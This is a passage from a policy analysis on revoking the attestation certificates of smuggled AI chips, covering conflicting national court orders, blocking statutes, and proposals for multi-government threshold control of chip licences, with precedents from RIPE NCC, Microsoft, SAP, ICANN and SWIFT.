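The order alarmed some members, partly because the registry was starting to issue certificates for internet addresses. Luck (2011) reminded the registry in *NCC acting on registrations pursuant to "police order"?* that it had promised to act on registrations, and by extension certificates, only with a valid Dutch court order. Its representative replied that, according to counsel, the registry would be liable for the consequences of refusing. Further legal advice contradicted this, and RIPE NCC unlocked the records on 10 January 2012.

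It also sued the Dutch state. The summary of its claim that RIPE NCC published gives only its own side, but the arguments are specific:

- The police had relied on a general article of the Police Act, which allows them to make citizens tolerate minor restrictions but not to make them do something.
- Dutch law did not allow anyone to seize data, and its provision for freezing data was meant to preserve a copy, not to stop a registry from updating its public records.
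- Prosecutors could not order a seizure just because a foreign authority had asked for help. A Dutch court had to approve it.
- Seizing the registry's servers would disrupt everyone who used them, and it wouldn't achieve the FBI's aim of preventing transfers.

The last point was a response to the prosecutor, who had reserved the right to seize the "RIPE NCC administration" without saying what that included. A similar threat against Nvidia's status service would be very effective, because shutting down its servers would also interrupt checks on honest customers' GPUs. Nvidia might then comply with a doubtful order about a few chips to protect its other customers.

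RIPE NCC kept the lock in place for nine weeks, even though it had lawyers and a reason to object. It later took the view that it had never been obliged to impose the lock. Nvidia might decide not to contest a police order over chips that belong to someone else.

Lifting the order also created a risk. In August 2012 RIPE NCC defended its decision to give some of the addresses to new holders. Dark Reading's *Some 'Operation Ghost Click' IP Addresses Back From The Dead* reported a warning from Barry Greene, a volunteer helping with the clean-up, that 200,000 to 300,000 computers were still infected. Whoever held the addresses could have taken control of those machines. The FBI had a good reason to want the records locked, but the Dutch authorities chose a weak legal basis for the order. A request to a Dutch judge under a more suitable law might have protected the victims for longer.

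### Speed, reach and secrecy

Two years is too long to wait for a decision about a diverted chip, but courts can act before a conviction. A judge can approve a seizure warrant within hours, and the Utah judge took about an hour to temporarily stop DigiCert from revoking a customer's certificates. Federal rules allow a temporary restraining order without notice to the other side if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. Such an order normally lasts up to 14 days, which would suit a hold on a certificate while the owner prepares for a hearing.

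Emergency orders bring back the problem of one-sided decisions, because the judge hears only the accuser. Private applicants normally have to provide money to compensate anyone wrongly restrained, but the US government is exempt. The Singapore firm might therefore win its hearing and still have no way to recover its losses. If Congress wanted courts to issue holds on certificates, it could pay for mistakes with money the government collects in forfeiture cases.

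The limits of a court's reach would be harder to fix. A foreign owner could come to an American court to defend its chips, at considerable expense. But if the owner faces criminal charges and stays abroad to avoid them, the judge can refuse to hear its claim in a civil forfeiture case. The judge can also refuse a claim from a company whose majority shareholder is a fugitive, so its other investors could lose their chance to contest the forfeiture.

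Secrecy is a more serious objection, since the government may have learned about a diversion from an informant or an intercepted message. Even ordinary smuggling cases can begin in secret. Alan Hao Hsu, the Houston businessman at the centre of Operation Gatekeeper, pleaded guilty in October 2025, two months before the Justice Department announced the case. The secrecy protected an investigation in which agents still had arrests to make, but it would also prevent a chip owner from answering the accusations against it.

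Judges have ways of handling secret evidence. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act, a judge in a criminal case can examine classified material privately and let prosecutors give the defendant a summary, provided it leaves the defendant substantially as able to mount a defence as full disclosure would. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has 11 judges who routinely review secret applications, but it usually hears only from the government. Britain uses special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who see the secret evidence and argue for the excluded person, but who generally can't discuss the case with that person after seeing it.

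A special advocate could question whether an informant was reliable, but only the owner would know which warehouse held the missing GPUs. The court would therefore have to give the Singapore firm at least the serial numbers and the approximate date of the alleged diversion so that the firm knew which boxes to open.

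## When one country's order is refused in another

An American judge could hear the Singapore firm's case fairly and order Nvidia to revoke the identities of the 600 missing chips. If the chips turned up in another country, a judge there might order Nvidia to restore them. This conflict does not appear to have arisen over an AI chip's certificate, but companies have had similar disputes over refinery software in India and email in The Hague. China has also confronted Nvidia over remote controls that its chips may not have.

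### Microsoft cuts off an Indian refiner

Nayara Energy, which is 49.13% owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft, runs a refinery in Gujarat, India, that can process 400,000 barrels of oil a day. On 18 July 2025 the European Union included Nayara in a new round of sanctions over Russia's war in Ukraine. Within ten days Microsoft had stopped providing services to the company, including Outlook email and Teams.

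Nayara complained that it could no longer reach "its own data" or use tools it had fully paid for, according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025). It also objected that the suspension rested on Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions, as quoted in WorldECR's *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension* (2025).

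That objection had some force, because an American company was applying European sanctions to an Indian customer. EU sanctions bind companies incorporated in the EU, and other companies for business they do there. Microsoft had reason to be careful because it has European subsidiaries, but it is much less clear that its Indian subsidiary had to stop serving an Indian refinery.

Nayara petitioned the Delhi High Court under India's Arbitration and Conciliation Act, which lets a judge protect one side's position before arbitrators hear the main dispute. It asked the court to make Microsoft continue the services in the meantime (Mishra, 2025, *Delhi HC to hear Nayara's plea for service restoration from Microsoft*). On 28 July Justice Purushaindra Kumar Kaurav issued a notice requiring Microsoft to respond. Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the scheduled hearing, and Nayara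 withdrew its petition.

The judge saw no reason to keep the case open once Microsoft had restored the services, but left Nayara free to return to court if the problem recurred (Yadav, 2025, *Nayara Withdraws Lawsuit as Microsoft Restores Services*). Nayara announced that the court had disposed of the petition in its favour (WorldECR, 2025). This overstates the result, because the judge never ruled on whether the contract allowed the suspension or whether EU sanctions excused it. The lawsuit may well have led Microsoft to restore the services sooner, but the public evidence for that is mostly the timing.

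### SAP gets a ruling

Nayara had a longer dispute with SAP, the German company whose software handled its accounts. SAP's Indian subsidiary suspended support in July 2025, and Nayara went to the same court that September. India had just changed its sales-tax rates, and Nayara said it couldn't issue invoices without an update that SAP had blocked.

Justice Amit Bansal declined to order SAP to restore the service immediately, saying, "It is not a straightforward issue." SAP's lawyer told him that the Indian subsidiary depended on its German parent for the service, and that SAP's officials would end up in a German jail if they restored it (Outlook Business' *Indo-Russian Oil Refiner Nayara Seeks to Restore SAP Software Services*). Nvidia could make nearly the same argument. Its subsidiary in India presumably can't change a certificate's status, and the people who can are subject to American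 criminal law.

On 21 September 2026 another judge, Vikas Mahajan, ordered SAP India to restore the services. He found that the suspension appeared to breach the contract (Business Standard, *SAP must restore Nayara Energy services*, 2026). The contract had no term letting SAP stop the services because of foreign sanctions, and SAP could provide support through its centres outside the EU (Business Today, *Nayara Energy gets interim court relief*, 2026). He also gave weight to Nayara's role in supplying roughly 8% of India's energy needs.

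The order is interim, so a later judgment could reverse it. SAP India has appealed. A two-judge bench left the order in force in November and set the next hearing for 11 January 2027, according to Amar Ujala's *रूसी कंपनी से संबंध पर प्रतिबंध* (2026).

In the SAP case, Nayara waited 14 months for its order. If the owner of 600 GPUs waited that long to have attestation restored, it would lose about $12 million at the earlier rate of $2 an hour per chip, or two-thirds of what the chips cost new. The chips would also be older by the time the certificates came back.

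The judge could also point SAP to a way of obeying both sides, because EU sanctions do not generally bind subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Nvidia would not have that option. American export controls apply to a chip wherever it goes, and General Prohibition Ten, the rule against servicing illegally exported items, also applies to people outside the United States. Even if Nvidia moved the status service to Singapore or Dubai, it could not lawfully vouch for a chip it knew had been smuggled.

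### The prosecutor's email

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague issued arrest warrants in November 2024 for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. On 6 February 2025 President Trump signed an executive order under which the United States sanctioned the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider.

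JusticeInfo quotes Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, as denying that anything the company had done amounted to a "cessation of services to the ICC". His denial concerns the court as a whole, which kept its services, so it does not rule out that Microsoft disconnected one of the court's users.

The question came up again on 10 February 2026, when Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, appeared before the British Parliament's Business and Trade Committee. According to the committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), he said that it was "the ICC's decision to terminate and respond to that sanction, not Microsoft's." When one MP suggested that Microsoft had been obliged to follow the sanctions, Milward answered, "We did," and added that the ICC can switch its own users on and off.

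Microsoft later asked Parliament to correct this evidence and apologised for an "inaccuracy", according to The Register's summary in Ground News' *Microsoft Throws Spox Under the Bus in ICC Email Flap*. The correction makes it harder to believe that the court acted alone. It is still unclear from public accounts who decided that Khan should lose his account, or whether somebody at Microsoft told the court it had no choice.

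The same argument could easily follow a chip's revocation. Nvidia would say that it had only changed a certificate's status and that the cloud company chose to reject the chip. The cloud company would say that its software was following Nvidia. Because Nvidia's service signs its answers, anyone who saved them could prove when the status changed, but not who had asked for the change.

European politicians treated the email report as a warning about depending on American suppliers. Barbara Kathmann, a Dutch MP, asked whether ordinary Dutch citizens could lose their Microsoft and bank accounts because of sanctions. The ICC replaced Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German product. Some of the sanctioned judges had more serious problems. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian, lost credit cards issued by banks in the Netherlands and Canada, according to Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen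 the case for European tech sovereignty*.

On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the court itself. American companies have about six months to end their dealings with it, and a licence lets them keep providing email, web hosting and video conferencing until April 2027. Peter Harrell, a visiting scholar at Georgetown University, thinks the licence is an attempt to avoid strengthening Europe's campaign for digital independence.

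The European Commission has published a notice encouraging companies to keep serving the International Criminal Court (ICC), but it has not yet used its strongest legal tool, the EU Blocking Statute, to forbid them to stop. Asked about the statute on 4 December, Commissioner Michael McGrath said only that the Commission was preparing for all scenarios, according to News' *EU Comission prepares for all scenarios to protect ICC amid US sanctions* (2026). The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, has called the statute a "nuclear option", though his government asked Brussels to get it ready (Voice of Vienna's *Europe Moves to Protect ICC From US Measures*).

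### China summons Nvidia over the H20

China objected to remote control of chips before the United States had ordered it. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with American limits on sales to China. The licence requirement of April 2025 stopped H20 sales there, but in mid-July Nvidia said the US government had assured it of new licences. On 31 July China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20 and submit supporting documents.

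The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for location tracking on exported chips. It also claimed that American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 had either function. Nvidia denied that it did, and later promised more generally that its chips had no kill switches. The Chip Security Act hadn't passed, but proposals like it were already hurting sales of chips that the law would not have affected.

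Chinese pressure on buyers increased in August. A social media account linked to state television called the H20 unsafe. Bloomberg reported that officials had sent companies notices discouraging them from using the chip, especially for government work. Later that month Nvidia reportedly asked suppliers to pause production.

Sales of Nvidia's H20 chip fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in late April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in late October. Colette Kress, the company's finance chief, said large orders never arrived because of geopolitical issues and stronger competition in China.

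The summons explains at most part of that fall, because the American licence requirement had already stopped the trade and Beijing had its own reasons to favour Chinese chipmakers. But the episode suggests that a government could respond to a power to revoke by telling its companies to buy something else, without suing Nvidia or proving that the power exists.

### The EU Blocking Statute

The EU adopted its Blocking Statute in 1996 to protect European companies from American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. It applies only to the foreign laws listed in its annex, which the Commission updated in 2018 after the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran. A European company covered by the statute:

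- must tell the Commission within 30 days if a listed law affects its financial interests;
- must not comply with a listed law, unless the Commission authorises it because refusing would seriously damage the company's or the EU's interests;
- can sue to recover losses that somebody causes by applying a listed law.

The annex to the EU Blocking Statute lists neither American chip controls nor the ICC sanctions, so a German cloud company that disconnected a GPU because BIS asked it to would not break the statute today. Social Europe's *Europe Already Has a Weapon to Shield the ICC From Trump* explains that the Commission could add a law through a delegated act, which needs no positive vote from the Council or the Parliament. Reboul (2026), in *The Clock Is Ticking*, urges the Commission to add the ICC sanctions before the American licence expires.

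The leading case on the statute is *Bank Melli Iran v. Telekom Deutschland*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in December 2021. Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank, had a branch in Hamburg that relied on Telekom for its phone and internet lines. American sanctions on the bank resumed in November 2018, and within two weeks Telekom gave notice to end all its contracts with the bank. Telekom's parent company did about half its business in the United States.

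Telekom argued that German law let it end the contracts without giving a reason. The court accepted that a company may have such a right but held that it can't use the right to obey a listed sanction. The customer usually can't see why its supplier left, so the court dealt with the burden of proof in two steps:

1. The customer points to evidence suggesting, at first sight, that the supplier was complying with the listed law. The timing of a termination might be part of that evidence.
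2. The supplier must then prove that it had another reason.

The court also held that the statute applies even if no American official has given the supplier an order. Before cancelling a termination, however, a national court must check that the consequences for the supplier would be proportionate. It should weigh the supplier's likely losses in the United States and whether it asked the Commission for an authorisation.

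Suppose the Commission added the American chip controls to the annex, and a cloud company in Frankfurt then refused to host a customer's GPUs after Nvidia revoked their certificates. If the revocation notice gave no reason, the cloud company could plausibly say it was protecting its tenants from compromised hardware. If the stated reason was "diversion, on information from BIS", the customer would have most of the evidence it needed for the first step.

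A vague revocation notice would protect the companies that act on it, which is awkward for anyone who wants the notices to be honest. If a notice gave the real reason, a cloud company would have to decide openly whether it was enforcing security or American policy.

The statute's effect depends on whether a company fears its penalties or U.S. sanctions more. German law sets a maximum fine of €500,000 for breaking the statute, while a bank that loses access to dollars could go out of business. IO+'s *New U.S. sanctions against the ICC threaten European sovereignty* (2026) makes this point about ING and ABN AMRO. Social Europe is more hopeful about the statute's effect on the ICC's caterers and electricity suppliers, which have much less to lose in the United States.

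Nvidia has a lot to lose there, and the statute covers its European subsidiaries but not the American parent company, which signs the revocations.

### China's blocking laws

China has two main laws of this kind, which cover different situations. The Commerce Ministry's January 2021 rules cover foreign measures that stop Chinese companies from doing normal business with a third country. An affected company must report the measure to the ministry within 30 days. If the ministry finds the measure unjustified, it can issue an order forbidding compliance. A company that still obeys the foreign measure may have to compensate the Chinese business it harmed, unless the ministry grants it an exemption.

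These rules would fit an American ban on a Chinese cloud company's business with Malaysia better than a revocation aimed at chips in Shenzhen. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, passed in June 2021, is broader. Article 12 forbids any organisation or individual to carry out, or help carry out, a foreign state's "discriminatory restrictive measures" against Chinese citizens and organisations. An injured party can ask a Chinese court to stop the conduct and award damages without a prior order from the ministry.

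In March 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued regulations for applying this law. Under them, the government may freeze assets, including intellectual property, as a countermeasure. Officials may also summon people who help enforce foreign sanctions and order them to change their conduct. The authorities can therefore act against a vendor without waiting for an injured customer to sue.

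After BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend processors might violate American export controls, China's Commerce Ministry said that anyone implementing or helping to implement the American measures could be breaking the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. The BIS warning was guidance, not an order to a particular company. If China took the same view of a BIS letter listing GPU serial numbers, it could treat Nvidia's revocation of those chips' identities as unlawful, even if the decision was formally Nvidia's own.

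A smuggler might still hesitate to sue. It would have to show a Chinese court that it owned the chips, and explaining how it got them could reveal that somebody had evaded Chinese customs duties. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that Chinese customs officers were increasing checks on imports of Nvidia chips. A company that had imported its GPUs openly, or rented them abroad, would make a much better claimant.

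### How a vendor gets caught between two orders

Suppose an Indian cloud company bought the 600 missing chips second-hand, paid a fair price and broke no Indian law. The Singapore firm needed an American licence to send them there and did not have one. BIS sends Nvidia a letter listing the serial numbers.

1. *Nvidia does nothing.* It now knows about the violation. If BIS treats attestation as a service, the civil penalty could reach $36 million, twice the value of the 600 chips. Individuals who deliberately break the rules can face up to 20 years in prison.
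2. *Nvidia revokes the certificates.* The Indian company's customers see a security warning and leave, which costs the company about $860,000 a month at $2 an hour per chip.
3. *The Indian company sues in Delhi.* Nvidia produces the BIS letter. The judge asks whether anything in the sale allowed Nvidia to withdraw a chip's identity because of foreign export rules, and follows the reasoning in the SAP case.
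4. *The judge orders Nvidia to restore the certificates.* If Nvidia obeys, it faces the American penalties in the first step. If it refuses, it can be in contempt of an Indian court, which can fine its local subsidiary or seize its property.

Nvidia would have trouble satisfying both governments by answering "good" to checks from India and "revoked" to everyone else. A verifier may accept a saved answer until it expires, so the Indian company could show a signed "good" response to a customer in Germany for up to a day at a time. BIS would also object to the answers Nvidia gave in India, since General Prohibition Ten has no exception for them.

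Citing the Indian order as a defence in an American court might help Nvidia, but the precedents are discouraging. In *United States v. Brodie* (2001), executives of a Pennsylvania company faced charges over sales to Cuba through foreign affiliates. They pointed to Canadian and British laws that forbade companies to follow the American embargo. The judge rejected this defence because those laws did not compel anybody to sell to Cuba. An order naming Nvidia and listing 600 chips would be much closer to compulsion, but Nvidia would risk a criminal trial by relying on that argument.

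BIS could reduce the conflict by licensing vendors to obey a foreign court while the case continues. The United States did something similar for the ICC when it allowed internet services to continue until April 2027. BIS might worry that smugglers would seek out sympathetic judges, so it could limit the licence to cases where the owner discloses where the chips are and allows an inspection.

Without such a licence, Nvidia has more to lose by disobeying Washington. Fourteen months of the Indian company's losses come to about $12 million, a third of the possible American penalty, and Nvidia's executives live in the United States. The calculation changes if India threatens Nvidia's future sales, since the next contract could easily be worth more than both sums.

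### When the chip is in Singapore or Malaysia

Neither Singapore nor Malaysia appears to have a general blocking law. Both say they are not bound to enforce other countries' unilateral controls or sanctions, but a smuggler may still be liable under either country's own laws.

In Singapore's best-known chip case, prosecutors charged three men with fraud in February 2025 for deceiving server suppliers about who would use their products. The law minister, K. Shanmugam, said the servers came from Dell and Super Micro and went on to Malaysia, and that the case involved about $390 million. Prosecutors had to show that somebody lied to a supplier to obtain the goods, which did not require Singapore to adopt the American export rules.

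A foreign judge could respect a fraud conviction as a reason for Nvidia to revoke the chips' identities, since the buyer would have broken local law as well as American law. Malaysian law offers another local ground. Since July 2025 it has required 30 days' notice before anyone exports or tranships a high-performance AI chip of American origin, or sends one through the country. If the 600 chips passed through Malaysia without that notice, Malaysian officials would have a case against the shipper.

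Revocation is harder to defend when the owner has not lied. If the Singapore firm promised nothing about resale and sold 200 chips openly to a Malaysian company, a Singaporean judge might see no fraud, even though American rules could have required a licence for the sale. Nvidia would then have to defend the revocation under its contracts, and it may not have one with the Malaysian buyer.

A sanctions clause in a contract doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Kuvera Resources v. JPMorgan Chase Bank* (2023), the bank refused to pay on letters of credit for a coal shipment because its internal list linked the ship to Syria, although the ship was not on the US Treasury's sanctions list. The letters of credit let the bank refuse payment if sanctions applied, but Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the bank had to prove that they did. Its own judgment about the risk was not enough, so it had to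 pay.

This ruling would help the owner of the 200 chips in the warehouse. If the owner's contract let Nvidia revoke a chip "subject to" American restrictions, Nvidia would probably have to show that each chip was in breach, whereas BIS might be able to act on a significant risk alone. A vendor that wanted the right to revoke on suspicion would need to put it in the contract, and buyers might then ask for a lower price or a quick appeal.

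Both governments also have practical reasons to avoid a confrontation, since they want American chips for their data centres and Washington can refuse future licences. Malaysia plans to tell data centres not to serve Megaspeed, which suggests that it will act against a company on the American list when it gains more by cooperating than by resisting. A small local owner with an honest explanation might therefore get less help from its government than Nayara got from an Indian court.

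### Who can enforce its view

The United States has the most power over whether a chip's certificate is revoked, because the vendor, the signing keys and most of the people who control them are under its jurisdiction. American courts often recognise foreign money judgments, but generally won't enforce a foreign order telling a company to break American law. An Indian or Chinese judge can punish Nvidia locally but can't change whether its status service reports a certificate as revoked.

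The country where the chips are has more control over whether anyone may use them. Its regulators can order a data centre to disconnect a server or keep it running, whether or not the chip's certificate has been revoked. They can also tell local cloud companies to ignore Nvidia's status service and trust a domestic list, much as Russia set up a national certificate authority for websites.

China could do this at scale because it has a large domestic market for computing. It has less commercial leverage over Nvidia than in 2025, now that licensed sales of the most valuable chips have stopped, but it can still act against Nvidia's assets and remaining business in China.

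In a smaller country, the effect of refusing a foreign order would depend largely on who rents the chips. A Malaysian court could order a data centre in Johor to keep the 600 GPUs online, and local customers might be happy to use them despite the revocation. But the court couldn't make a bank in London accept the GPUs if the bank's software rejected their certificates. If most of the owner's income came from customers like that bank, the owner could lose that income even after winning in Malaysia.

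## Proposals for an international body to hold the power

A body with members from many countries might issue a revocation that a judge in Delhi, a regulator in Kuala Lumpur and a bank in London would all accept. No such body exists for AI chips. Researchers have proposed several, mostly to restrain dangerous AI development. Most of these bodies would have the power to disable chips, which goes further than revoking their certificates. The proposals are still useful here because either power needs a rule for how many governments must agree before an owner loses something it paid for.

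### Designs on paper

The most far-reaching proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects AI much smarter than people to be catastrophic unless development stops for a time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. An Executive Council, initially made up of those two countries, would govern it, and a technical body would coordinate compliance checks. Nobody could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility.

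The plan relies on inspectors with physical access, because Scher and colleagues doubt that remote attestation works on chips nobody has found. An owner could decline to update the firmware. Their limit would also simplify the case of the 600 silent chips in Singapore. Nobody would need to prove that the chips had crossed a border, since 600 unmonitored chips would break the rule whether they were in Singapore or Shenzhen. But if both council members had to agree, China could block action over chips in China, and Singapore would have no vote on chips in its own territory.

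Another set of proposals would build the agreement into the chip. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would attach a separate "guarantee processor" to each accelerator, in a tamper-resistant enclosure. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes operating licences much like those in Representative Foster's plan, except that several governments could hold the keys. A licence might need a signature from any one of them, from a majority or from all. The chip would need renewed licences to keep running, because its owner controls what information reaches it and could block a signal to stop.

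Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, proposed enforcing usage licences for AI chips in firmware. His *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a version that is harder to defeat, in which thousands of small security blocks across the chip would each control an essential piece of its logic. Each block starts with an allowance of zero at power-on and generates a random number. The owner sends this number to the authoriser, who returns a signed licence valid only for that number. The licence adds to the allowance, and computing uses it up. Petrie recommends that several independent parties share control of the signing keys, so that one theft can't unlock every chip. He doesn't specify who those parties should be or how they should decide.

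*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a still tighter arrangement, in which a regulator approves each job before a chip runs it. Members of an international body with that power would have far more decisions to disagree about.

Nobody has built a prototype of multi-party control over AI computing, according to Ansari. The open problems include managing the keys, choosing the signatories and deciding what happens when one of them doesn't reply.

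### Splitting a key among five holders

A threshold signature is valid only if a set number of key-holders take part. A common method of dividing the key, published by the cryptographer Adi Shamir in 1979, treats the secret key as the height at which a curve crosses the vertical axis and gives each holder a different point elsewhere on the curve. For a three-of-five rule, the curve is a parabola, because it takes three points to determine one.

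Suppose the key is 7 and the curve is *f*(*x*) = 7 + 2*x* + *x*². The five holders receive the curve's values at *x* = 1 to 5, which are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. The first three can recover the key by combining their values with fixed weights:

3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 1 × 22 = 7

Any other three holders can do the same with different weights. Two holders can't, because for every possible key there is a parabola that fits their two points. A four-of-five rule needs a cubic instead of a parabola. Real systems use very large numbers and do the arithmetic modulo a large prime.

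Each holder uses its share of the key to produce part of a signature. The parts combine into an ordinary signature, and the holders never reassemble the key. If Nvidia certified the group's public key, existing verifiers could probably check the signature without modification.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a simpler method for firmware updates. The chip stores a list of approved signers and accepts an update once enough of them have signed it separately. This reveals who signed, which a threshold signature normally hides. A chip's owner should prefer separate signatures on a revocation, because they show which governments approved it and need to explain it.

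Neither method helps if Nvidia creates the whole key first and keeps a copy. The holders can prevent this by generating their shares jointly, so that the complete key never exists in one place. GPUs already on the market are harder to cover, because Nvidia could keep reporting them as "good" unless verifiers also consulted the group.

### Three of five or four of five

Imagine that the United States, China, the European Union, India and a bloc of smaller importing countries hold one key each. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest a collective seat of this kind for smaller states. The number of signatures needed to revoke a certificate determines how easily the holders can abuse or obstruct the power:

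| Signatures needed | Holders who must collude to revoke wrongly | Holders who can block a justified revocation | Keys the group can lose and still act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Four of five | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Five of five | 5 | 1 | 0 |

If *k* of *n* holders must sign, it takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals to block. Aarne and Petrie give the number as *n* − *k*, which is one too few. If two of five holders refuse under a three-of-five rule, the other three can still sign. The number needed to collude, *k*, and the number needed to block always add up to *n* + 1, which is six here. Each extra holder an abuser must recruit therefore reduces the number needed to block by one.

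Under the three-of-five rule, the United States could revoke the 600 chips' certificates with help from the EU and India, even if China objected. Under the four-of-five rule, China could block the revocation with one ally. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to demand enough votes to block a decision alone. Giving all five members that power would make either rule require unanimity.

A rough calculation shows how the stricter threshold could block justified revocations. Suppose a false accusation has a 10% chance of persuading each holder, independently of the others. At least three will sign about 0.9% of the time, and at least four about 0.05%. If an accusation is true and each holder signs with a probability of 80%, the three-of-five rule approves the revocation 94% of the time and the four-of-five rule only 74%. If true and false accusations are equally common, switching to four-of-five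 blocks about 25 justified revocations for each wrongful one it prevents. Whether the switch is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to punish an honest owner than to miss a smuggler.

The weak point is the assumption that the governments' errors are independent. If all five read the same convincing but wrong BIS file, all five may sign, and the error rate rises back towards 10%. Extra signatures protect an owner only if the signers check the facts separately, for example by sending someone to the warehouse or asking for another country's customs records.

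### How a deadlock ends

If revocation needs signatures, a deadlock leaves the chip trusted. If renewal needs them, a deadlock cuts it off. Suppose two of the five holders want to act against the 600 chips, two want to leave them alone and the fifth doesn't answer:

| Rule | Result of the deadlock | Who can cut the chips off |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation needs three signatures | Chips stay trusted | Any three who sign |
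| Revocation needs four signatures | Chips stay trusted | Any four who sign |
| Renewal needs three signatures | Chips lose their licence | Any three who don't sign |
| Renewal needs four signatures | Chips lose their licence | Any two who don't sign |
| Renewal needs one signature | Chips keep running | Only all five together |

The UN Security Council's sanctions on North Korea show how much it matters whether a measure continues or lapses without a new vote. The sanctions have no end date, but the panel of experts that monitored them needed a new mandate every year. Russia vetoed the renewal in March 2024, and the panel closed at the end of April while the sanctions remained in force.

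Renewal also makes blackmail possible. In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, all the approvers must sign any change to the rules, and each version of the rules expires after, say, three months. They describe a government that secretly finds a way around the restrictions on its own chips and then refuses to sign updates, which shuts down everyone else's chips. To prevent this, a majority can extend the current version.

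They also consider licences that any one of several major states could sign, so that a chip would be disabled only if all of them refused. An honest owner in Singapore and a smuggler would then each need only one government willing to sign. Aarne and Petrie want licences to help with the "missing chips problem", in which a government claims to have lost chips that it is secretly using. A government that can issue licences could license those chips itself.

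The other governments would want proof that a key holder had not signed a licence, which is hard to provide. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, it would probably take hardware-backed evidence from every device containing the holder's key. If any one of the five holders could issue a licence alone, all five would have to supply this evidence. If a licence needed three signatures, evidence from any three holders would be enough, because the other two couldn't issue one by themselves.

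A chip diverted just after a three-month licence renewal could run for three more months. Petrie's off-switch paper suggests licences lasting days, which is long enough to repair a broken connection but probably not to settle a diplomatic dispute. Each day without a licence would cost the owner of 2,000 GPUs about $96,000 at $2 an hour per chip. The flexHEG reports suggest a less severe alternative, in which a chip with no current licence falls back to a basic mode that still permits small clusters. They warn that this would be technically difficult and that a flaw in the basic mode might be impossible to fix without the owner's cooperation.

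The domain-name coordinator ICANN already runs a renewal system with several key-holders. It keeps the key that secures the root of the domain-name system at two American sites, each served by seven volunteers from around the world. At least three of a site's volunteers must help to unlock the key, normally four times a year, and each session produces three months of signatures. If the signatures ran out, software that checks them would start rejecting lookups. When the pandemic stopped the volunteers from travelling in April 2020, they sent ICANN's staff the keys to their safe-deposit boxes and watched remotely as the session produced nine months of signatures. ICANN was right to keep the internet working, but the deadline led the volunteers to rely on the people they were there to check. Licences for millions of AI chips would put much more pressure on key-holders to take shortcuts.

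### Ukraine's request to ICANN

ICANN has also faced a demand much like one a chip body would face. In 2022, Ukraine asked it to act against Russian domains and certificates and to shut down root servers in Russia. Göran Marby, ICANN's chief executive, refused within days, explaining that the organisation had no authority to impose sanctions, had no control over certificates and could not disconnect a country's domains on its own initiative.

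ICANN's refusal protected a system that works only while every country uses it. If ICANN had agreed, governments far from the war would have had a reason to build their own domain name root. Importing countries would probably trust a chip body with an equally narrow mandate, but it might rarely revoke a chip's identity.

ICANN is a non-profit company in California, subject to American courts and sanctions law. Ukraine had no legal power over it, so the refusal doesn't show that ICANN could resist the American government.

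### SWIFT and the law of its host

SWIFT, a cooperative of banks based in Belgium, carries payment messages between more than 11,000 institutions. It describes itself as neutral and leaves decisions about sanctions to governments. In March 2012 the EU forbade it to serve listed Iranian banks, and SWIFT disconnected them two days later. In 2022, six days after the invasion of Ukraine began, the EU published a ban on serving seven Russian banks and gave SWIFT ten days to comply.

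All 27 EU governments had to agree to the Russian measure, so a body that requires unanimity can act quickly when its members want the same thing. The governments still protected their own interests. The first list left out Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and Gazprombank, which handled many payments for Russian gas.

These sanctions expire unless every EU government agrees to renew them, normally every six months. In January 2025 Hungary held up the renewal until a few days before the deadline. A deadlock therefore helps the target, and a temporary hold on a chip's certificate could work the same way. Three of the five key-holders could impose a hold that ends after 30 days unless four agree to extend it. Without an extension, the owner of the 200 chips in the warehouse would recover their identities without persuading anybody.

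A bank on the EU's list can also go to court. In January 2013 the EU's General Court annulled the listing of Iran's Bank Mellat because the Council, which represents the member governments, had not adequately supported its reasons. The bank stayed on the list during the appeal. The Council lost the appeal in February 2016, a month after a nuclear agreement had lifted the sanctions. The owner of a revoked chip would not have even this slow remedy unless the treaty created a tribunal.

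SWIFT's experience in 2018 is a more discouraging precedent for an international cooperative trying to resist Washington. The EU had updated its blocking law to counter the restored American sanctions on Iran. That November, SWIFT nevertheless suspended some Iranian banks after the US Treasury secretary warned that SWIFT itself could face sanctions. It cited the stability of the financial system. Washington would have even more influence over a chip body that depended on Nvidia to carry out its decisions.

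### How the IAEA reaches a finding

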